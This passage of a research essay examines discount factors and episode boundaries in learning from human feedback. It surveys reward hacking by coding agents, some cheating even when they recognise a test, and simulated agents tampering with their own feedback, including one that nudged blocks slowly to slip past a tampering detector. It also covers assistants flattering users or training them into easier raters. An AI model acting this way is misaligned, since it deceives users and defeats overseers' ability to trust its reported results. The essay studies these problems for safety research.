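None of this removes a loop that earns more reward than the intended behaviour, as the endless Pong rallies showed. Leike and colleagues called the rallies reward hacking but did not suggest a shorter horizon. The team's protections against positive circuits seem to be a lucky side effect, since each had a sufficient reason of its own and the paper never mentions the problem.

### Approval-directed agents

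A simple oversight is less likely because Christiano had himself proposed a short-sighted design, the approval-directed agent, on 1 December 2014. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Later ratings don't count, so this is myopic optimisation with $\gamma = 0$. Hugh does the looking ahead, because he is supposed to give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences.

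The proposal has the same basic form as TAMER, but Christiano was interested in safety rather than fast training. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem. But if Hugh is careless with his ratings, Arthur just behaves carelessly, and Hugh can notice and correct this. The designers of an approval-directed agent also have to decide very little in advance, since Hugh can judge a new situation when it comes up.

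The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates waiting at 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because a delay is so minor compared with a collapse, waiting has the higher expected rating and Arthur waits.

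Christiano acknowledged that the weaker judge, Arthur or Hugh, limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Leike and his co-authors criticized value feedback for the same limitation in 2018.

He was still developing a short-sighted design not long before he and his colleagues published a far-sighted one. In a note added to the 2014 essay, he wrote that he now thought approval-directed agents could probably come from powerful search or from gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and that he hoped to publish a clear account of this work by the end of 2016.

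### Reward engineering and long time horizons

Christiano's writing on reward engineering, the problem of choosing rewards that lead an agent to behave well, is closer to the 2017 method. In an essay from 30 May 2016, he considered an agent that acts for a whole episode and then receives one reward from an overseer who looks at the transcript. He mentioned that the overseer could compare two behaviours instead of scoring one. This agent does take into account what happens later in the episode. His main worry was that the overseer might know less than the agent, for example when the agent copies an existing picture and the overseer cannot find the original.

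*Reward engineering*, from Christiano's blog on AI control, proposes training a learner to predict human judgements and using its predictions in place of real feedback when that feedback is too expensive to collect often. The 2017 reward model does this, which connects the 2017 paper to Christiano's earlier work through the cost of feedback. The proposal leaves the choice of discount factor open, because the learner could predict approval of an action, for an agent with $\gamma = 0$, or the reward for an event, for a far-sighted agent.

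Christiano addressed long time horizons in another essay. A decision might affect cancer treatment decades later, and in principle an agent rewarded for human happiness could learn to take this into account. But he thought no agent could learn such long dependencies by trial and error, and gave a 40-year horizon as an example. At the Atari agents' 15 steps per second, 40 years is about 19 billion steps, so $\gamma$ would have to be about $1 - 5\times10^{-11}$, and the agent would have to wait decades to see the result of one attempt. He argued that the only real approach was to build the overseer's expectations about long-term consequences into the reward.

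In the same essay he listed "artificially high discount rates" among the aids that play a central role in practical reinforcement learning. A high discount rate normally means a low $\gamma$. He saw these aids as hints that help an algorithm find good behaviour, and did not want them to change the definition of the task. If he applied this view to the 2017 experiments, he would have regarded $\gamma = 0.99$ as only a practical setting. But the version of the essay in the collection he began publishing in 2018 gives no original date, so it isn't evidence of what he thought before June 2017.

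These views don't conflict with the 2017 method. An algorithm can learn by trial and error over seven seconds of Pong, but a person has to forecast effects that take decades. The same designer could sensibly use a far-sighted agent for Pong and approval for the long-term effects without having changed his mind.

The 2017 paper does not mention approval-directed agents or cite any of these essays. It aimed to show that human feedback could work with the most successful algorithms of the time, and a short-sighted agent would have been a poor demonstration of that. The two lines of work therefore look like separate projects that shared an author and an interest in feedback that takes little human effort. The essays make it very likely that Christiano had thought of having the labels account for long-term consequences, but they give no reason to think that he considered doing so in these experiments.

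The paper and Amodei both describe the discount factors as coming from ordinary reinforcement learning, so that origin is almost certain. The plan to match true-score agents would very likely have ruled out $\gamma = 0$ if anyone had suggested it, but it is unknown whether anyone did. There is no direct evidence that the team studied the case for short-sighted learning from human feedback and rejected it, and little evidence that they overlooked the issue.

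## Language models from 2019: one response as the whole episode

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Three of the 2017 team, Christiano, Brown and Amodei, took part. The training went as follows:

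1. The model writes four responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one.
2. A reward model learns to give each finished response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, using the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two options to four.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

Unlike the 2017 reward model, which worked step by step, this one scores the whole response at once. Ziegler and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original language model $\rho$, which kept the text natural:

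$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Training ran for two million episodes with $\gamma = 1$, and each episode was one prompt and one response. The responses were short, at 24 tokens for story continuations and up to 75 for summaries. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description.

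*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses the same settings and gives them in a footnote. The reward model scores only entire summaries, the episode ends when the policy produces the end-of-text token, and $\gamma = 1$.

InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) extended the method from a few narrow tasks to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained the policy in what they call a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where each pull pays out once and doesn't affect the next. The environment presents a prompt, scores the response and ends the episode. Training took 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, with no discount. (The $\gamma = 27.8$ elsewhere in the paper is the weight on ordinary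 text mixed into the training.) Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

### Far-sighted over tokens, short-sighted over turns

Whether this training is short-sighted depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a token, the return from token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$G_t = r(x,y) - \beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\rho(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

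so the first word gets credit for the full score of the finished response. At the Atari agents' $\gamma$ of 0.99, the first token of a 300-token reply would get only 5% of it.

If a step is a turn of conversation, the same training has $\gamma = 0$, because the episode ends before the user answers and nothing in the next message can affect the credit for the reply. Knox and colleagues separate the problem of choosing a reply, which is the action the human reacts to, from the problem of writing it token by token, which just makes that choice manageable. Farquhar and colleagues likewise define a step as ending with a reward or a response from the environment, so a reply is one step however long it is.

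Suppose a user asks for help with a program that keeps crashing, and the assistant can give one of three replies. The scores are invented.

| First reply | Score now | Score of the next reply | Total over both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the error message | 0.9 | 0.2, because the program is now losing data | 1.1 |
| Ask to see the error log | 0.6 | 0.9, because the assistant can now fix the fault | 1.5 |
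| Talk the user into an easier project | 0.5 | 1.2, because anything the assistant writes will work | 1.7 |

Training on single responses favours hiding the error. A learner that counted the second turn would ask for the log instead whenever $0.6 + 0.9\gamma > 0.9 + 0.2\gamma$, which holds for $\gamma$ above about 0.43. The angry second message may well appear in training as a separate prompt. The model then learns to answer it as well as possible, but the low score never counts against the earlier reply that hid the error.

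The third reply shows the drawback of training over more than one turn. It earns the highest total score over two turns because it makes the user easier to please. Training on single responses gives the model no incentive to learn it, but this protects only against strategies that take more than one turn. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a single reply that flatters the user can still earn a high score.

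A rater who foresaw the lost data could rate the first reply lower right away, but then the person would again be the one looking ahead, as in TAMER. It is hard to tell how much InstructGPT's contractors did this. For a time, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

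Giving each response a single score, however long it is, also removes positive circuits. The remaining danger is a response that never ends. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the reward model learns only from the end-of-text token, so an unfinished response has no defined score and is usually given −1.

The old problem would come back if a developer added up the scores of all the replies in a conversation. An assistant that solved a problem in two replies worth 0.9 each would earn 1.8, while one that took ten replies worth 0.4 each would earn 4.

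### Safety or convenience

Nothing suggests that these teams chose single-response episodes for safety. In the early work they had little choice, because a summary has no next turn. Ziegler and colleagues describe their approach as "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation" and give no safety reason for ending the episode after one response. They discuss safety in their conclusion, but there they call for more interaction between people and models and name dialogue as a particularly relevant use of the method.

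InstructGPT could have treated a whole conversation as the episode, since about 8% of its prompts were chat. When Ouyang and colleagues describe the bandit environment, they say only that they are following the summarisation work. Convenience would be enough to explain the choice, because a prompt can come from a file but someone has to write the user's second turn.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also follows the summarisation work. The policy writes one response to each prompt and receives the score at the end of that response. The paper's wording is confusing because it calls each response a "timestep" and a full conversation one "trajectory", which wrongly suggests that credit passes between turns.

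The most telling case is Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Its developers could generate the next turn, because Sparrow played both user and assistant in conversations of up to 12 statements. But they still treated each statement as a separate episode, with no explicit discounting inside it and no credit from later statements.

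In Sparrow, each web search was also a separate episode, although a search query is only as useful as the answer it leads to. Raters chose between finished answers, some of them based on search results, and their choices also served as judgements of the queries. A query's score could therefore reflect the answer that followed, even though the episode ended with the query.

Knox and colleagues call the treatment of multi-turn dialogue as a bandit problem "an unexplained decision", though they argue that it does no harm if the scores are really advantages. Much like the 2017 discount factors, this setting suited one kind of task and passed to the next project with the rest of the method.

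### Preferences between whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) aim to train language models to plan ahead over a conversation, which they contrast with the "myopic reward maximization" of single-turn training. In their example, a chatbot that lacks information can answer at once or ask the user for details, and a rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the conversation continues.

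So they collected preferences between complete conversations. The credit for reply $y_h$ at point $x_h$ in a conversation of $H$ turns is

$$Q(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{P}(x_{H+1}\succ\pi') - \alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}_{h'}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(x_{H+1}\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation to one produced by a rival policy $\pi'$, and the KL terms penalise drift from the original model. There is no discount, so the first reply gets as much credit for the outcome as the last. The judge gives a verdict only once, at the end, so making the conversation longer earns no extra reward.

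In their main experiment, one model played a teacher and another a student with a preferred way of learning. Google's Gemini Ultra compared the lessons, without human judgements. The team trained models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and compared training on whole conversations with training on single replies. For the single-reply version, they asked Gemini Ultra to consider each reply's effect on the rest of the lesson.

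When both teachers were trained with the ordinary reward-model method, the multi-turn teacher won 55% of the comparisons judged by Gemini Ultra for the smaller model and 82% for the larger. A teacher trained with the team's own algorithm, which compares the current policy's conversations with each other and uses no fixed reward model, beat the single-reply teacher 72% of the time for the smaller model and 95% for the larger.

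A further baseline separates the learner's horizon from the labeller's. For each pair of candidate replies, the team played out the rest of the lesson from each one and preferred the reply that led to the better lesson. The labels therefore took later turns into account, but the learner still optimised one reply at a time. A smaller judging model nevertheless preferred the multi-turn teacher to this baseline 59% of the time. It also rated the teacher trained on played-out lessons no higher than the one trained on the judge's guesses (48.5%).

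Shani and colleagues suspect that such labels go out of date, because they describe how a lesson would have gone under the old policy. This is a problem for short-sighted learning from far-sighted labels, though collecting new labels during training might reduce it.

They also trained a model to play a car dealer, with the sale price as the reward. Their algorithm, which learned only from which of two conversations was better, averaged a reward of 57.1, compared with 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the price itself. One preference per conversation was evidently enough to learn from, at least with simulated customers.

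### Agents rewarded for the outcome

Language-model agents search the web, run programs and edit files over many turns. *What and When to Distill* (2026) traces how their training moved from human preferences to rewards that a program can check, and then to methods that score a whole multi-turn attempt.

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical set-up. The agent takes $T$ turns, thinking, acting and seeing the result in each one, and then gives a final answer. The complete attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards, so it does not need a critic.

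Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so before any rescaling each successful attempt gets an advantage of $+0.75$ and each failed one gets $-0.25$. The basic method gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. If a successful attempt spent 15 of its 40 turns on a dead end, training reinforces those turns as strongly as the one that solved the task. The 2017 reward model similarly spread a person's choice evenly over the steps of a clip, but a clip lasted less than two seconds.

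| Source | One episode | Discount | How far back the final score reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | One response of up to 75 tokens | None ($\gamma = 1$) | First token of the response |
| Ouyang and colleagues | One response | None | First token of the response |
| *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | One statement in a longer dialogue | None | First token of the statement |
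| Shani and colleagues | A conversation of about 10 turns | None | First turn of the conversation |
| *Self-Credit*, basic method | A whole attempt at a task | None | First turn of the attempt |

None of the five papers uses discounting, so the change in horizon comes entirely from where the episode ends and doesn't show up in a comparison of $\gamma$ values alone.

Much of the research from 2026 tries to divide the credit more finely. The final reward covers a long series of decisions but, as *TRACE* (2026) puts it, "does not identify which turns made the answer more or less likely". *TRCA* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding rewards for individual steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the response was under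 the model. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

*ProCredit* (2026) comes closest to testing a discount. During training, it runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states to detect when the agent makes progress, and credits the turn responsible. Discounting the credit for early turns worsened performance. This fits the corridor example, where the first moves matter as much as the last but bring no reward of their own.

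These papers describe published research methods. The companies behind the most capable agents may divide credit differently.

### Reward hacking

Training on single responses did not prevent reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy whole sentences, apparently because copying kept summaries accurate and let hurried raters check them quickly. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones of Reddit posts 96% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, optimising the policy more strongly for the reward model's scores improved the summaries at first but then made them worse, until the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

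Coding agents have more opportunities for reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) reports it in 70.5% of cases for GPT-5.1-Codex and 84% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips. On ALE-Bench, a set of open-ended optimisation problems, the rate across models was 44.1%. The gap between the measured score and the work's real quality widened as agents got more steps. But the paper tested finished models, so "more steps" means a longer attempt, not a longer training horizon.

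*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that on hard problems the leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. Some do so even when they recognise that they are in a test environment.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides direct evidence about training from an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers took the original model and two versions with added character training, meant to instil rules or values, and trained all three on multi-turn coding tasks they knew were hackable. They then tested the models on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the hacking.

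It is less clear how much the long horizon contributes. When every turn shares in the final reward, an agent can learn to search for a leaked solution in one turn and submit it in a later one. With $\gamma = 0$ over turns, the search would get no reward unless somebody approved of it. But an agent may need only one turn to write code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, and gpt-oss-20b already cheated often on single-turn tasks before the extra training. None of these three studies varied how far back credit ran, so their results don't separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of an easily cheated reward.

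## Arguments for and against training on immediate approval, 2020 to 2023

Knox and Stone recommended a low discount factor because mostly positive human reward led far-sighted agents to repeat the same loop of actions. By 2020, some safety researchers favoured $\gamma = 0$ for a different reason. An agent that gets no credit for future rewards gains nothing in training from influencing how people will judge it later.

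Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. If training maximises total satisfaction, the assistant may learn to change the user, for instance into someone who gives high ratings out of habit. Suppose one turn of flattery lowers the current rating by 0.2 but raises every later rating by 0.1. With discount factor $\gamma$, the later gain is worth $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the immediate loss whenever $\gamma$ is above two-thirds. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate loss counts, so training discourages the flattery even if the user never notices it.

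When a robot frog never reaches the water, its designers can easily see that it has failed, and they can respond by making the task continuing. The failure is harder to notice when an assistant has trained its user to be easily pleased, because the assistant looks successful. A more capable assistant would presumably be better at training its user in this way.

The argument concerns only what training reinforces. An assistant might still flatter people because it learned the habit elsewhere. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 also doesn't stop training from reinforcing a single action that immediately raises its own rating, such as a flattering reply.

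### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues' remedy for the single action is to stop scoring the action that the agent takes. Their method builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents. At each step:

1. The agent samples an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently samples a second action $k$, the query, from the same policy.
3. A person scores how good $k$ would be in the current state, taking long-term consequences into account.
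4. The algorithm uses the score to make $k$ more or less likely.

For the policy-gradient version, the last step is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(k\mid s) \qquad \tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the person's true approval and $c_{s'}$ is the amount the agent's tampering has added to the score by the time it arrives. This is the COACH update with the query in place of the action taken.

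Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score given. If the agent learns from the score for the action it took, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Now suppose it learns instead from the score for a query, an action chosen separately from the one it takes, and that it currently tampers half the time. Queries about working then score 6 on average and queries about tampering score 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still leads by 1.

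The general proof relies on $a$ and $k$ being independent. The tampering therefore contributes $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(k\mid s)]$ to the average update, and the second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1.

With a discount factor of 0, the agent gets no credit for tampering that raises its reward later. Decoupling also removes the credit for an action that corrupts its own score, but it requires a person to judge actions the agent never took.

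### The tampering experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world that stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The researchers counted an episode as tampered with if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

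The approval scores came from a network rather than people. The network had learned action values in a version of the task where the blocks didn't matter.

| Agent | Discounting | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary far-sighted learner | $\gamma$ above 0 | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | $\gamma$ above 0 | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | $\gamma = 0$ | 26% | 9.5 |
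| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | $\gamma = 0$ | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | $\gamma = 0$ | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | $\gamma = 0$ | 6% | 13.7 |
| Far-sighted learner with feedback it could not corrupt | $\gamma$ above 0 | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve knocking a block by accident, and the best decoupled agent did no worse. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions gathered apples until they happened to come across a block, threw it, and went back to the apples. We would expect this behavior from an agent that takes chances to tamper but never creates them.

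The drop from 78% to 18% does not isolate the effect of the discount factor, because the labels changed along with the horizon. The ordinary learner received rewards, while the approval agents received action values. These labels were also nearly ideal, since they came from a network that had already learned the task from uncorrupted rewards.

The detector is a useful comparison because penalising bad behaviour is the obvious alternative. It caught all tampering by a previously unseen agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

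Decoupling made little difference in a second 3D task, where the approving network had learned to dislike tampering. All the agents with $\gamma = 0$ tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. But short-sightedness alone isn't enough when an action can corrupt its own score at almost any step. In 1,000 small random worlds with 10 states and 4 actions, where corruption was much larger than reward, the decoupled agent reached 80% of the approver's return in every world, while the agent without decoupling did so in only 35%.

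Independent sampling can still go wrong because the policy changes during training. When it tampers often, it also often requests feedback on tampering, so those queries tend to receive inflated scores. In a two-action example, decoupled Q-learning settled on the right action in 98% of runs with a correction for this problem and in 15% without it.

The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. An assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is good breaks this assumption, because it raises the scores of queries about persuasion itself. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also expect that people would approve high-level actions, such as a whole plan for a lower-level controller, and one such action could contain a long series of tampering steps.

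### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, had argued earlier in 2020 that myopic training has major drawbacks and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit. He defined myopic training as training with $\gamma = 0$ on a supervisor's approval, given without seeing the outcome.

His first premise is that forecasting is much harder than recognising a good result. Suppose an agent sends an email. A far-sighted trainer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for a helpful reply, and reward whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. The learning algorithm then passes credit back to the email. A myopic trainer has to score the email immediately, before seeing any reply. To train a very capable agent this way, the trainer would have to anticipate every method the agent should learn, and so would need to be more intelligent than the agent.

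He then argued that approval can always be rewritten as reward. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for each action, then $M$ is the optimal action value for the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

In the four-cell corridor, a supervisor who knows the optimal values gives an approval of 0.81 for moving forward from cell 1. The best approval in the next cell is 0.9, so the equivalent reward is $0.81 - 0.9\times0.9 = 0$. The same calculation gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move, which matches the original reward. A far-sighted agent given that reward should behave identically to a short-sighted agent given that approval.

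Myopic training therefore need not produce a model that thinks myopically. If the approval reflects long-term consequences, a model can predict it well by working out those consequences. For example, if a grandmaster rates each of a chess program's moves and the program scores well, it has probably learned to look ahead.

Ngo accepted that the equivalence breaks down when the agent can interfere with its own training. A far-sighted agent would then learn to seek out situations where it can raise its reward, while a myopic one would not systematically do so. But he thought an agent was very unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its training code. If it did so, it would be because it already wanted to, and by then the harm would be done. (The agents in the block world stumbled on tampering easily, but its designers had put the blocks in their way.)

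Manipulating a human supervisor takes less technical skill than altering code, so Ngo treated it separately. He imagined a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. An accurate prediction includes the propaganda, which may win the supervisor over and so raise the first paragraph's score. If the prediction is too vague to persuade anyone, it is probably also too vague for training a model to do detailed work. For example, a supervisor can't reward a model for making a rocket's nuts and bolts without foreseeing which ones the rocket will need.

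### What the replies changed

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, agreed with Ngo about how much effort forecasting takes and about myopic thinking. But he defended myopic training on the grounds that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. For example, an agent in a well-known boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race, but nobody watching would have approved of each turn.

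In the corridor, training on approval limits how far the effect of a labeling mistake spreads, but it doesn't make the agent more tolerant of the mistake where it occurs. Suppose the agent can also step backward, and the supervisor mistakenly adds 0.2 to the label for staying in cell 2. With approval labels, staying there scores 1.01 and going forward scores 0.9, so the short-sighted agent gets stuck in cell 2, but from cell 3 it still walks to the goal. With reward labels, staying in cell 2 forever is worth $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, so the far-sighted agent turns back even from cell 3. In cell 2, both agents make the wrong choice once the mistake exceeds 0.09.

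Ngo replied that this assumes mistakes in separate labels are unrelated. A supervisor who approves of whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining power when power leads to berries, and will make that mistake everywhere. Shah answered that the supervisor would notice this and disapprove. Ngo pointed out that an equally observant supervisor could give a negative reward.

Shah and Ngo still disagreed about whether people are better at giving approval than reward. The experiments with virtual dogs and with COACH support Shah's view that they are, since trainers commented on actions and rarely gave rewards that a far-sighted learner could safely add up. But those trainers already knew the right path. Ngo was thinking of agents that find strategies their supervisors don't know, in which case people may be able to judge an action only by imagining its results. Shah expected the overseer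 to be more capable than the agent, perhaps because it had help from other copies of the model.

Shah also objected to how Ngo had compared the methods, arguing that the overseer should have the same information under both. If a far-sighted trainer can wait until the end of an episode before giving rewards, a myopic trainer should also be allowed to wait, and then score each action knowing what happened.

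Ngo accepted that this was possible and called it semi-myopia, but he noted that it can reward deception. If an agent's first nine actions mislead the overseer into thinking that the tenth result is wonderful, an overseer who looks at the whole episode will raise the scores of all nine, as a far-sighted algorithm would have done. The overseer, rather than the algorithm, has then passed credit back to earlier actions, including credit for the deception. A defender of myopic training therefore can't fully let the overseer see the results while also claiming that the agent earns nothing by influencing them.

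Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a case where Ngo's novel example does not apply. If the model learns only to copy what an overseer would have written, nobody scores its output by the consequences, so training rewards propaganda only if the overseer would have written it too. Ngo accepted the exception but doubted that copying would produce competitive systems.

Ngo's points about the difficulty of forecasting and about myopic thinking therefore hold. His equivalence also holds, but only where the agent can't affect its feedback, and the safety argument is about cases where it can. In those cases, $\gamma = 0$ helps to the extent that the overseer gives labels before the agent can influence them. The claim that errors in approval are milder needs evidence from hard tasks, and the thread contained none.

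### Process supervision

When a language model writes out its reasoning, trainers can naturally give feedback on separate steps. Process supervision gives each step its own label, while outcome supervision bases the label on the final answer.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) connect rating single actions to tampering. They note that with such ratings, a change in the user's later preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it. They describe decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback. However, their experiments tested only whether process supervision improves performance on math problems.

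A 70-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. It wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. An outcome reward model learned to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. A process reward model learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

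| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement of right final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement of right final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Copying, then reinforcement of whole solutions | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
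| Copying, then reinforcement of single steps | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded only for final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained to copy human solutions, but their reasoning was worse. One model reached the right number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

The last row shows the myopic method, in which Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. This did about as well as reinforcing whole solutions, so the short horizon did little harm here. But the model had already learned most of what it knew by copying, and the figures for flawed reasoning are noisy. The 3.4% could be anything from 0 to 6.8%, depending on how strictly one counts the raters' disagreements.

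The short-sighted learner also benefited from labels that took later steps into account. Annotators had to mark the first step that was wrong or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer, and judging the second condition required looking ahead.

The outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, while the final-answer labels it had learned from matched them 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other domains, manipulation may well lead to a high rating.

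In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 human step labels. Their process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, more than an outcome model or majority voting. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

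The two large models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process model. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data. They suggest this is because a step label shows where the mistake is, whereas an outcome model has to infer it. Since the safer method also performed better, they wrote that it had a "negative alignment tax".

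Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are evidence only about reward models, not about what a model learns to do when it optimises step scores.

### Why step rewards are not always myopic

Step labels don't determine how far ahead the optimiser looks. An ordinary far-sighted algorithm can give each step credit for the scores of all later steps. Suppose a model introduces confusing notation in step 2 that hides an error in step 9 from the reward model. Training on summed scores reinforces the notation. Setting $\gamma = 0$ over steps prevents this unless the notation itself scores well.

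Adding up scores also favours longer solutions, just as it would favour longer conversations. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores instead, so a solution with twenty steps scoring 0.99 each gets 0.82, and one with five such steps gets 0.95. They had seen something like a positive circuit in an early phase of collecting labels, when each solution continued from a step that the annotator had accepted. Some solutions went on at length with sensible remarks that made very little progress.

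Multiplying doesn't make the method myopic, because the search still picks whole solutions. Whether a step is kept therefore depends partly on the steps after it.

Step labels can also depend on whether the final answer is right. Human step labels are expensive, and several later methods do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, introduced in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). The basic idea is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step can get a score of 0.75.

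The 0.75 is an estimate of value under the model's current policy. An agent trained on it with $\gamma = 0$ doesn't count future rewards, but it still learns to prefer steps that lead to later success, because the estimate already includes that success. This is Ngo's semi-myopia with a program as the overseer. If those six continuations succeed by exploiting a flaw in the answer checker, the step that set up the exploit still gets 0.75.

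| Source of the step label | Each step optimised alone | Step scores added up |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement made before the later steps exist | Later results earn the step nothing | Later judgements earn it credit |
| Success of sampled continuations | Later results earn it credit through the label | Later results earn it credit through the label and the sum |

Only the top left cell has the property that motivated myopic training in 2020. Even there, an agent can take a single step that deceives whoever judges it.

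Later work also qualifies the performance results. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. These findings are compatible with Lightman and colleagues' results, because the exam questions in that study were new but not much harder than the training problems.

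Some researchers now use formal checks to label steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from the proof-checking language Lean, then trains a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. The labels don't depend on a person's forecast or the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, and instead checks automatically that each operation meets its specification.

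Such checks suit mathematics and programs, where a step can be right or wrong on its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that for agents that act in the world, the correctness of an action is seldom clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. These agents also have the most opportunity to influence the outcomes that people see.

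## What comparisons measure: reward or advantage, 2022 to 2024

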